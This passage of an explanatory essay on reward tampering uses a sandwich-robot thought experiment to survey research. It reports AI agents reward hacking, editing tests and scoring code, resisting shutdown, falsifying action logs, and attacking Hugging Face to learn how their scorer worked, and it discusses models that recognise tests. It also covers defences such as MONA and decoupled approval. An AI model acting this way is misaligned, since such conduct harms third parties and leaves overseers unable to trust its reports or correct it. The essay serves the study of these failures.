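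More varied training can help. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a small grid world while monsters chased them. Agents earned +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. They could also collect shields, each of which could destroy one monster but earned nothing by itself. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and picked up fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes. Training in 100-step episodes fixed this, because those episodes included periods without monsters.

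For the sandwich robot, the missing episodes are ones in which the button is pressed with no sandwich on the plate. Pressing the button would produce a high reward, so if these episodes were added and nobody corrected the reward afterwards, the robot would learn to go for the button, as Taylor feared.

Learning during use has a similar limitation. In another of the grid worlds, an agent that never stopped learning got reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. It recovered because its mistake reduced its reward. A robot that presses its own button gets more reward, so further learning would reinforce pressing it.

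### Language models and their scorers

So far, the best evidence of trained systems interfering with their own evaluation comes from language models. In an early experiment in 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether mild forms of gaming a task lead to worse ones. They trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, then gave the models access to the code that computed their reward. Across about 33,000 trials, the models changed that code in fewer than one in 500.

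Turner counts this result in his favour, because the models nearly always left a badly guarded reward alone. It worried other people because the models occasionally altered their reward without having been trained to. Both readings are fair, but the models are too old to show what current ones would do.

By 2025, models were exploiting their scorers without any such experiment to encourage them. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, gave them programming and AI research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users didn't want it, so they hadn't misunderstood the task.

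Telling a model not to do this doesn't always work. In one test reported in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a model exploited the scoring in 80% of runs with the original instructions. When the instructions asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, the figure was 95%.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning such behaviour can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Its researchers gave a model information about how to cheat and trained it in coding environments from the company's real training programme. The model learned to cheat, and then also misbehaved in tests unrelated to how code was scored, including by attempting sabotage.

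Turner argued in 2025 that none of this contradicts him. He distinguishes finding an unintended way to complete a task from trying to increase the reward signal itself, and thinks nearly all the known cases are the first kind. For example, a program that contains the expected answers instead of calculating them is more like the fake apricot than like pressing the button.

MIRI describes a case from OpenAI that fits this view well. A reward model gave slightly higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained with it began to mention them. OpenAI then used some of that text to train further models, and the habit grew. As far as anyone can tell, the models had just picked up a habit that happened to earn reward.

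The distinction is less clear in other cases. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* also mentions models that modified the tests or the scoring code. By the definitions used for the sandwich room, this is reward tampering, even if the model's goal was only to pass.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test would separate the task from the grader's approval and see which one the model follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by training copies of a model on made-up documents to change what they believed their grader rewards. In one version the grader rewarded completing the task, and in another it rewarded honesty. They then tested the copies in situations where a model couldn't both complete the task and be honest.

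In one such situation, the model had promised something to a supervisor and had to break the promise to complete the task. The researchers used a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run that focused on capabilities. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. Its written reasoning often stated that the grader's preference was the reason.

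The researchers also compared an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, with a version deliberately trained to exploit its scoring. Changing the grader's supposed preferences shifted the ordinary version's behaviour in the grader's favour by 33% on average, compared with 86% for the version trained to exploit scoring.

This counts against the view that reward only instils habits, because a habit of keeping promises shouldn't depend so much on a document about the grader. Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can make models seek reward more as training goes on. Part of the effect may have an innocent explanation, because a model trying to do what its developers intended might treat the grader's preferences as evidence of their intentions. That explanation seems less convincing for the version trained to exploit its scoring.

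But the o3 version didn't tamper with anything. It chose between two things that a grader might like, so its behaviour fits the goal of pleasing an observer at least as well as the goal of getting a high number. Turner has said he would be proved wrong if ordinary training produced a system that, across varied tasks, chooses higher reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time and also tries to influence the reward signal itself. He now considers this more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models are trained on so many stories about AI systems that crave reward, but he still predicts that it won't happen spontaneously.

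### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to influence a scorer. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which they did not intend.

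OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

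The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives OpenAI's earlier account, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded otherwise after reading the agents' reasoning. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. They spent most of their later effort trying to fool that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

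OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. They attacked a company because of a mistaken belief about their grader.

METR looked at the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, counting every reason an agent gave:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
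| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions or earlier records were the main reason for about 30%. These figures are rough because AI agents did the classification, and the investigators, who had six days at OpenAI to get through more than a thousand very long records, didn't have time to check it carefully.

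Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely stopped them. They also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. At least 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, all of them apparently small tests. When the agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the automatic scorer, not a person.

These agents seemed to want a passing score and to care little how they got it, like a robot in the sandwich room that wants the button pressed. But some of them risked or gave up their own chance of passing to find out something useful for the others, which a robot that cared only about its own reward wouldn't do. One agent with plenty of time left agreed to end its run for an experiment after others urged it to. It reasoned that its chance of passing might already be close to zero because it had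 seen an answer it wasn't supposed to have, and if so, it gave up little by stopping. Others helped when they had nothing to gain, and one researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included working with other agents.

The investigators weren't asked to find out how training had produced this behaviour, so the incident doesn't show whether Turner or his critics are right. The agents may have learned to seek high scores in general, or to keep trying every possible route when a task looks impossible. Either way, they treated the scorer as an obstacle they could study and work around, as Taylor expected of a capable robot.

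### What a computer shares with the sandwich room

All these systems were software agents working on computers. Like the robot, they could affect how they were scored, and the skills they needed for the task also helped them interfere with the scoring. In ExploitGym, the skills for doing the task and for interfering with the scoring were almost the same, because the task was to break into software.

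OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, and a discovery by one of them could reach hundreds of others within hours. A single kitchen robot gets a few attempts an hour, and a bad attempt may break its arm or the jar. A person across the room can also see a gripper moving towards a button, while a change to a file may go unnoticed for days. The general-purpose models that controlled robots in the *RoboQuest* tests often couldn't open a drawer.

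The agents also knew a lot about scorers before they started, because they had learned about tests and cheating from text and had read a description of the test they were taking. A robot would have to discover the button's purpose for itself if it had learned everything from camera images and its own movements, but not if it used a language model as its planner. Many robot developers now build on such models. The evidence from software is therefore more useful for predicting whether a robot would think of going for the button than whether it could reach it.

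### A robot dog and its off switch

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a related experiment with a physical robot, using a shutdown button instead of a reward button. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog that had to patrol a room. The model could see through the dog's camera and give movement commands. A big red button on the premises, labelled as the dog's shutdown button, would switch the robot off at its next action if pressed.

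When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the code that handled it. This happened in 52 of 100 trials in simulation and 3 of 10 with the real robot dog. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In simulation, explicitly telling the model to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it.

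Nobody was rewarding the model during the patrol, so the experiment can't show that it was seeking reward. It may have been trying only to finish the job, like the robot with the right goal that still keeps people away from its off switch. The dog also didn't have to fight anyone for the button, because the model could interfere through the software. The robot in Taylor's room may likewise have an easier route to the reward than walking across the floor.

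*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that people have read too much into such results. It examines a larger study of software agents by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models avoided being shut down. Telling the models to comply cut the rate of avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that this is enough to predict that future systems will resist when doing so would cause a catastrophe.

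## Keeping the button out of reach and testing that it stays there

Nobody can yet tell from a robot's training whether it will go for the reward button, so its trainers have good reason to protect the button. The easiest way, which needs no new equipment, is for the observer to give the robot a low rating whenever it reaches for the button.

### Low ratings for attempts

A low rating works as long as the observer sees the attempt, recognises it and still controls the button. That should be enough for a robot that keeps bumping the button by accident. The method is riskier in a kitchen than in software, because the robot has to make attempts before anyone can rate them, and a practice attempt with a knife can cut a real cable. Trainers could use a dummy button, but then the robot may learn to avoid only dummies. It may also overgeneralise and stop wiping the part of the counter where the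 button stands.

Demski objects that trainers would have to know in advance everything that deserves punishment. He adds in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that if people operate the button, they have to recognise any attempt to interfere with the hardware, take over the button or manipulate them. A robot that has learned not to touch the button may still cut its cable, and if it learns not to do that either, it may still threaten the observer.

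An experiment with a language model supports him. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a model summarise loan applications, then use its own summary to accept or reject each one. A second model read the summaries and penalised any allusion to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

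After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than that and incurred almost no penalties. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then to base its decision on the tone of the description. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its score fell sharply.

The penalty probably didn't teach the model to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the model still used tone. The penalty didn't stop the model either, though anyone who looked only at the number of violations would have thought it had.

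Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They still recommend monitoring current systems and fixing the problems found. This works only if someone notices the bad behaviour, finds a fix that doesn't ruin the robot, and can still switch the robot off and replace it, all before it does serious harm. These conditions seem realistic for the kitchen robots of 2026, which can't plan an attack on a button, but they are much less safe to assume for Taylor's robot.

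### A sealed room

The next option is to put the button where the robot can't reach it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter develop a very strict version in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

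The agent maximises reward only within the current episode. Nobody outside the room can help it until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed. A plan to take over the world would therefore not increase its reward, even if it knew exactly how to carry it out.

The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum between the layers. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't touch the hardware. He enters rewards by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole setup. The paper estimates that the operator's risk would be well below a coal miner's.

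Even this leaves a gap, the same one as in the magic-box example. The agent might suspect that its reward is the number stored in the computer, not the number the operator entered. It might then try to trick the operator so that, once outside, he starts something that later changes the stored number. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter deal with this by making the agent prefer explanations that need little memory to work out what happens during an episode. They assume that an explanation needs more memory if it also has to track the outside world. They prove that if the preference is strong enough, the agent will, with probability close to 1, eventually stop considering such plans. The proof covers only the long run, and the algorithm would have to simulate the entire world, so nobody can build it.

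The design fits a sandwich robot badly because its agent can only print text, while the robot has grippers and a knife and would be in the room with the operator. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue that an agent that can only threaten harm outside the room isn't very credible, because the operator can leave and do nothing. But a robot with a knife can carry out a threat against the operator before he leaves.

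The rule about the door also gives the robot a reason to keep it shut. In the earlier 100-step example, the robot earns 0.9 for every ten steps. If someone opens the door halfway through, it loses the reward for five sandwiches, a total of 4.5. A text-only agent can do little about this except talk, but a robot can hold the door shut. A robot that serves people also needs the door open all the time, for bread deliveries and for the people who ordered lunch.

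A more practical arrangement is to bolt the arm to a table and put the observer and her button in another building. This makes it much harder for the robot to seize the button or grab her. But she sees the sandwich only through a camera, which makes her easier to fool, and a robot bolted to a table can't deliver the food. The cable and the software also still connect the two buildings.

Trainers could also protect the reward itself. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested rewarding an AI with secret numerical keys, generated before the AI exists and stored where people can destroy them if it tries to steal them. The first key would give the AI 99% of all possible value, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on. Suppose cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next key, and rebelling at least a 2% risk. If a lost key means no more keys, cooperating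 is slightly better, because it is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the total value, while rebelling is worth at most 0.98, even if success brings every key.

Byrnes quotes this proposal in *Reward button alignment* (2025). He points out that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal with values like these, and he considers the keys only slightly better than a button on a wall. He thinks this kind of security only delays the trouble.

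### Taking the button away

Once the robot makes good sandwiches, the trainers could stop training and remove the button. If the robot's learned goal is a sandwich, or something that looks like one, it should carry on as before. But if it has already learned to aim for a pressed button, removing the button is too late to prevent that.

According to Byrnes, the kind of AI he has in mind needs only a few presses to start wanting more, just as a person needs only one delicious meal at a restaurant to plan a return visit. He thinks such an AI, if it gained power, might build more reward buttons and connect them to itself. If someone unscrewed the button from the counter, a robot like this would still remember it and might look for it, or for parts to make another.

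The trainers should find out what the robot wants before they rely on removing the button. They can disconnect the button, leave it within reach and watch what the robot does. If the robot presses it anyway, it has probably learned to want the press. If the robot ignores it, it may want a sandwich, but it may also have worked out that the button is disconnected.

Removing the button also takes away the observer's way of correcting the robot. A kitchen robot may fail on a different table or in different light, and without ratings it can't learn to do better there. If the trainers bring the button back for more training, they also bring back the risk that the robot will go for it.

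### Approving one action at a time

The protections so far don't change the training objective. Another approach is to change what training reinforces so that the robot never gains from a plan to seize the button. The simplest way is to shorten the horizon because, as calculated earlier, a robot gains nothing from seizing the button if the episode ends before it can press it. But a robot trained to maximize reward over only the next few seconds also has no incentive to fetch the bread.

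Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in 2014. An *approval-directed* agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest, with each action rated on its own. The overseer thinks about the future, and the agent only has to choose an action she approves of now. In *Approval directed agents*, he argues that if the agent makes many small decisions, the overseer can think at length about each one, and the system as a whole can become much smarter than she is. He expects this approach to keep most of the benefits of an agent that pursues a goal.

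The observer approves when the sandwich robot fetches the bread, because she knows that sandwiches need bread. She disapproves when it moves the knife towards the button's casing, because she sees no way for this to help with lunch. She doesn't have to guess what the robot is planning.

It is less clear how to build such an agent. In March 2026 Byrnes returned to the question in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. He describes the aim as a system that wouldn't lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to, and says this is harder than it sounds. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, the family of training methods that Christiano hoped would produce these agents. Byrnes has never believed any of these methods would work very well. Demski also questions whether anyone can trust the learned model of what people approve of, and whether such a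 system can compete with one that plans ahead.

### The blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues turned approval of single actions into a training method and tested it on a small version of the button problem. The test is based on a toy problem about an agent that can interfere with the sensor its reward depends on, which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published in 2015.

The agent moves around a grid, usually 4 by 4, that contains two boxes. The bottom left corner has a hole, and a camera in the bottom right corner points along the row towards it. The designers want one box in the hole. The agent gets +1 for each box it pushes in and −0.01 for every step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, or after 50 steps.

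The agent can push one box into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera's view. It then pushes the other box into the hole unseen, and the first one after it. Suppose the honest plan takes 8 steps and the blocking plan 20. The returns are

honest plan: 1 − 0.08 = 0.92

blocking plan: 2 − 0.20 = 1.80

The designers' scoring, which the agent never sees, gives +1 for the first box and −1 for the second. The blocking plan scores −0.20 on this measure. As with the reward button, the agent gets the most reward by disabling the equipment meant to stop it from cheating.

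Ordinary reinforcement learning picks actions by

reward now + expected reward later

The new method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), replaces the second term:

reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the agent's prospects, and she has to give it without seeing what the action leads to. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward. The reward comes only through the second box, many steps later, and MONA doesn't pass it back to earlier steps. The overseer sees no use in a box in front of the camera, so she gives the move low approval and the agent never learns to make it.

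In the experiment, a program played the overseer. The researchers computed the best policy for the designers' scoring and used its expected return from each position as the approval. Then they varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised:

- With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box, as intended.
- With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more and more often.
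- With random errors in the approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed to finish the task. Even with large errors, though, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without any blocking.
- With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it blocked the camera less than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

The results were similar when the researchers trained neural networks instead of computing the policies exactly. They also started one set of runs from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed that behavior. This suggests that a short horizon does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

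In another version, there were four translucent boxes, and the agent needed up to three of them to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it started cheating. This suggests that guarding the button and shortening the horizon work well together, because if seizing the button takes longer, trainers can let the robot plan further ahead. But they would have to guess how quickly the robot could seize the button, and the robot may be cleverer than they are.

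A second experiment was closer to real use than the grid, which is tiny and whose overseer already had the perfect solution. A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that was scored on those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the first model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Under MONA, with the same rewards, the model wrote a program that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but it did better on tests it hadn't written.

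### What approval costs in a kitchen

MONA gives up some performance almost by definition, since it doesn't maximise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have marked the move down, so MONA would probably never have learned it. MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's approval is perfect, and it does at least as well as an expert if approval is based on how well that expert could expect to do after each action. People are already good at making sandwiches, so a sandwich robot would lose little by being limited to methods they understand.

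The extra labour is a bigger drawback. If trainers divide sandwich-making into eight steps and rate each one, 1,200 attempts need 9,600 judgements instead of 1,200 success labels. A reward model could supply most of these judgements, but then the robot may learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

The trainers also have to decide how long a step is. An observer can't usefully judge a twitch of one joint, but "prepare the bread" may leave the robot enough time to get to the button and press it. MONA doesn't protect against a trick that fits inside a single step. One subtask might be a reasonable length. In the memory system that let a robot make grilled cheese, one part names the next subtask before another part moves the arms. The observer could rate the subtask when the system names it, though the robot would still get a higher rating by making a bad subtask sound good.

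The observer must also judge each step before she sees how things turn out. The loan experiment suggests that hindsight is dangerous, although Christiano lists it among the aids an overseer could use. In one version, the researchers based approval for a summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The tone of the summaries began to indicate nationality again, even though the model was still optimising one step at a time. If the observer approves of whatever turns out to raise the final rating, she will approve of steps towards the button.

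In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to justify the loss. That was before the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents spent hours on steps that could be rewarded only through a later score.

### Asking about an action the robot didn't take

Approval of single actions can still fail if one movement is enough to press the button, because that movement can corrupt the observer's rating of it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) removes the gain from corrupting the rating by asking the observer about a different action from the one the robot takes.

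At each step, the robot independently samples two actions from its policy. It carries out one, and the observer rates the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating. This is a narrower form of the decoupled feedback described earlier, in which a robot asks about one situation while in another.

Suppose the robot either adds cheese, which the observer rates 1, or presses the button, which she rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives in that step. The robot currently does each half the time, so the average feedback for each action is:

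| Action | Observer's true rating | Feedback if she rates the action taken | Feedback if she rates a separate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add cheese | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the ordinary arrangement, pressing the button scores 9 more than cheese. In the decoupled one, the extra 10 depends on what the robot did, not on which action the observer was asked about, so both actions get it half the time. Cheese stays ahead by 1, the difference between the observer's true ratings. The general proof also relies on the fact that adding an equal amount to the feedback for every action doesn't change, on average, which actions training favours.

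The observer only has to think that pressing the button is a worse next step than adding cheese. She doesn't need to know that pressing it corrupts her feedback. This gives the method an advantage over penalties, which work only for the tricks people recognise.

The guarantee assumes that her ratings reflect the long-term consequences of each action, and that tampering adds the same amount whatever the question. A clever robot could break the second assumption by rewiring the button to send 10 for every question about pressing and 0 for every question about cheese, instead of adding 10 to everything. With the same half-and-half policy, pressing would then average 5 and cheese 0.5, so training would favour the button again. If the robot glued the button down so that every answer came out the same, it would learn nothing from the answers. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic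 kinds of tampering don't meet their assumption about tampering.

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent can corrupt its own feedback. Most simulators deliver the reward directly to the learning algorithm, where the agent can't touch it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces the simulator and suggests using it as a routine check on new training methods. Agents trained with standard algorithms tampered with their feedback, while those trained with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still did the task well. The approval came from a program and was accurate by design, so the experiment doesn't show how the method copes with a person's mistakes.

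In a real kitchen, the observer would have to judge actions she never sees. She could manage this if the robot can describe them in words, such as "spread the butter". She could also rate each proposed action before the robot carries it out. The action then can't affect its own rating, but the robot has to wait until she answers.

### Three hundred trials without an attempt

Whichever protections the trainers choose, they will want to test the finished robot. Suppose they run 300 trials in which it could go for the button, and it never does. If the true rate of attempts is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is

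(1 − p)ⁿ

If the robot goes for the button in about 1% of trials, the chance of seeing no attempts in 300 trials is 5%. At 95% confidence, seeing no attempts is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 1%, or 10,000 attempts in a million sandwiches. The robot may be perfectly safe, but 300 trials can't distinguish it from one that goes for the button every few hundred sandwiches.

A useful rule of thumb is that the upper limit is about 3/n. If each trial takes 200 seconds, the limit in the shirt-folding test described earlier, a single robot working without a break would need:

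| Trials with no attempt | Highest rate still plausible | Attempts in a million sandwiches | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 7 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 69 days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 19 years |

A fleet of robots would shorten the testing, and so would a realistic enough simulator. The trainers should count failed and abandoned attempts too, since they learn a lot when a robot reaches for the casing and stops. A single attempt in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the rate of attempts to about 1.6%.

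The trials also have to be independent. If the kitchen looks the same every time and the robot always reacts the same way, 300 trials amount to one trial repeated 300 times. The trainers need to vary where the button is, who is watching, how much time is left and whether the sandwich is going well. They also have to rerun the trials after each round of further training, because the result applies only to the version they tested.

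### Robots that are too weak, or that notice the test

A robot that can't open the button's cover will pass every trial, so testers can't tell from its passes what it would do if it were stronger. Even if the third robot in the earlier table had passed thousands of trials, testers could not have predicted from them that the fourth had more to gain from the button.

Trainers can partly correct for this by making the button easy to get. They can leave the cover open, put the button next to the bread and send the observer out of the room. REALab applies the same idea to training methods by letting even a fairly simple agent tamper. A robot that leaves an unguarded button alone provides better evidence than one that leaves a locked button alone. But these conditions are unusual, and a capable robot might realise that somebody had arranged them.

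Suppose the robot recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of the 300 trials then show what it does when it thinks nobody is checking. If r is the share of trials it recognises, the upper limit becomes roughly

3 / (n × (1 − r))

which is 10% here, or 100,000 attempts in a million sandwiches. If it recognises every trial, the trials provide no evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use.

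Events in 2026 make this more than a theoretical worry, at least for software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on what they believed about their scorer, and the version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. Neither case compares how a system behaves in tests and in ordinary use, but they show that a system can know a good deal about how people evaluate it, and that such beliefs can change what it does. A robot with a language model as its planner probably also knows what a test is.

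The trainers can look for this by running some trials that are obviously tests and others disguised as ordinary work. If the robot went for the button in none of 300 obvious trials but six of 300 disguised ones, they would have good reason to ignore the clean result from the obvious trials, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time.

Recording ordinary service is the best way to hide the check from the robot, because there is no staged test for it to recognize. A camera above the button could count every approach during thousands of real lunches, at almost no extra cost. But an attempt during a real lunch can succeed, and a robot planning one has a reason to block the camera first.

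## Scoring the predicted state of the room instead of the reward

A robot has no reason to block that camera if it doesn't value the button. Trainers could try to arrange this by having the robot predict what each plan will do to the room and score the predicted room with its current goal, rather than choose the plan that should bring the most reward. A plan to seize the button then scores badly, because the predicted room contains no sandwich.

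To score the predicted state of the room, the robot needs a world model, a learned representation of its surroundings that it uses to predict the effects of its actions. It also needs a rule that gives high scores to the states people want. We assume for now that this rule is right. The next section covers how the robot could learn which feature of the room people mean.

### Two changes to the score

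In the earlier 100-step example, a reward-maximising robot that is certain to get the button compares a reward of 9 for making ten sandwiches with 80 for pressing the button. If the robot instead maximises the value of the sandwiches it expects to make, it compares 9 with 0. The value of pressing the button stays at 0 even if the episode is longer or the button is less well guarded, because pressing it makes no sandwiches.

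At step k, a robot that maximises reward picks the plan with the highest expected value of

rₖ₊₁ + rₖ₊₂ + … + rₘ

where rₜ is the number it will receive at step t and m is the last step. The alternative is to maximise the expected value of

U(Sₖ₊₁) + U(Sₖ₊₂) + … + U(Sₘ)

where Sₜ is the state of the room at step t and U is a *utility function*, a rule that gives each state a number for how good it is. In the example, U is 0.9 whenever the robot has just finished a sandwich and 0 otherwise. The number rₜ comes out of the reward channel as it will be at step t, after anything the robot has done to it. U is the rule the robot has while it is planning, so nothing it does to its equipment later can raise the score of the plan.

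This combines two changes, and the first is not enough without the second. Demski points out in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that a system which judges plans with its current utility function has no incentive to manipulate what that function will output later. But if people trained the function on camera images, the system still gains by fooling itself. His example is a system that should build bridges and instead plays a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. To rule that out, the function has to score the world and not the picture:

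| What the robot scores | Does seizing the button help? | Does a photograph in front of the camera help? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward it expects to receive | Yes | Yes, if the observer relies on the camera |
| The camera images it expects, using its current rule | No | Yes |
| The room it expects, using its current rule | No | No |

Taylor and colleagues credit Daniel Dewey (2011) and Bill Hibbard (2012) with early attempts at the last of these designs. Both started from AIXI and tried to have it learn a utility function over states of the world instead of maximising reward. The designers must then specify what a world state looks like, how plausible each utility function is before any evidence, and how the agent's observations bear on which one is correct. Given these, it is easy to define an ideal agent that maximises expected utility, but Taylor and colleagues think specifying them still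 needs significant research.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, describes Dewey's proposal a little differently, as a utility function over the agent's whole history of observations and actions. The camera images in that history can include a convincing fake, but the history also includes the action of putting the photograph in front of the lens. A rule that scores histories could therefore still give the robot a lower score, provided it can detect that the action was meant to fool the camera.

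### Which incentives go away and which remain

Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna analyse such designs with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decisions and the quantity it maximises. For Taylor's robot, one path would run from its actions through the sandwich to the reward, and another from its actions through the button to the reward. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to what it maximises. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that there is one.

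They treat two kinds of tampering separately: changing the rule that computes the reward, and giving that rule false inputs.

#### Changing the rule

Their first remedy for changes to the rule goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. The robot evaluates all future states with the rule it has at the moment of planning. If θₜ stands for the rule's settings at step t, this replaces

R(Sₜ; θₜ) with R(Sₜ; θₖ)

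in the sum that the robot maximises at step k. Later settings no longer feed into the score directly, so the robot gains nothing by rewriting its rule to give full marks to an empty plate.

Changes to the rule can still affect the score indirectly, through the robot's later behaviour. Suppose the rule wrongly favours ham, and the observer is about to correct it to cheese halfway through the 100 steps. The robot will then spend the second half making cheese sandwiches, which its current rule scores at 0, so it expects a score of 4.5 instead of 9. It has no incentive to change the rule itself, but it would gain up to 4.5 by keeping the observer away from the software.

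The designers can remove this incentive too by making the robot plan as if it will keep following its current rule whatever happens. It then expects 9 whether or not she corrects the rule, and blocking her would only waste time. After the correction, the robot makes cheese sandwiches. But it also won't protect its rule from accidents, such as a spilled drink or a bad software update.

The four researchers work through a similar case in a grid world. The agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its initial rule rewards rocks. Walking past a person corrects the rule, and stepping on certain tiles switches the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. The best policy depends on the objective:

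| Objective | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Maximise the reward received | Set both rewards to +1, then collect rocks and diamonds |
| Use the current rule and plan for changes to it | Avoid the person and the tiles, and collect rocks |
| Use the current rule and ignore changes to it | Leave the tiles alone, don't avoid the person, and collect diamonds |

These are the optimal policies for each objective, so we can't infer from them what a trained agent would do. The argument also assumes, among other things, that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the robot's rule, the robot might change the rule to convince them that it will cooperate.

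Another option is for the robot to treat everything the observer tells it as evidence about a fixed goal that it can't influence. Corrupting the evidence would then only leave the robot worse informed. But it may still have an incentive to get more evidence, and might forcefully interrogate her about her preferences. It may also ignore a genuine correction if it misunderstands how people give feedback. And if the goal is defined as how much she likes a plan, the robot can often raise its score by manipulating her. Demski calls this the "hard problem of wireheading". Wireheading is a common name for an agent's interference with its own reward.

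A variant uses the rule she would have ended up with if the robot had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as standing in the corner. The robot then gains nothing by threatening her, because it can't change what she would have said if it had stayed in the corner. But the robot may also ignore a correction that she makes only because of something it has actually done.

#### False inputs

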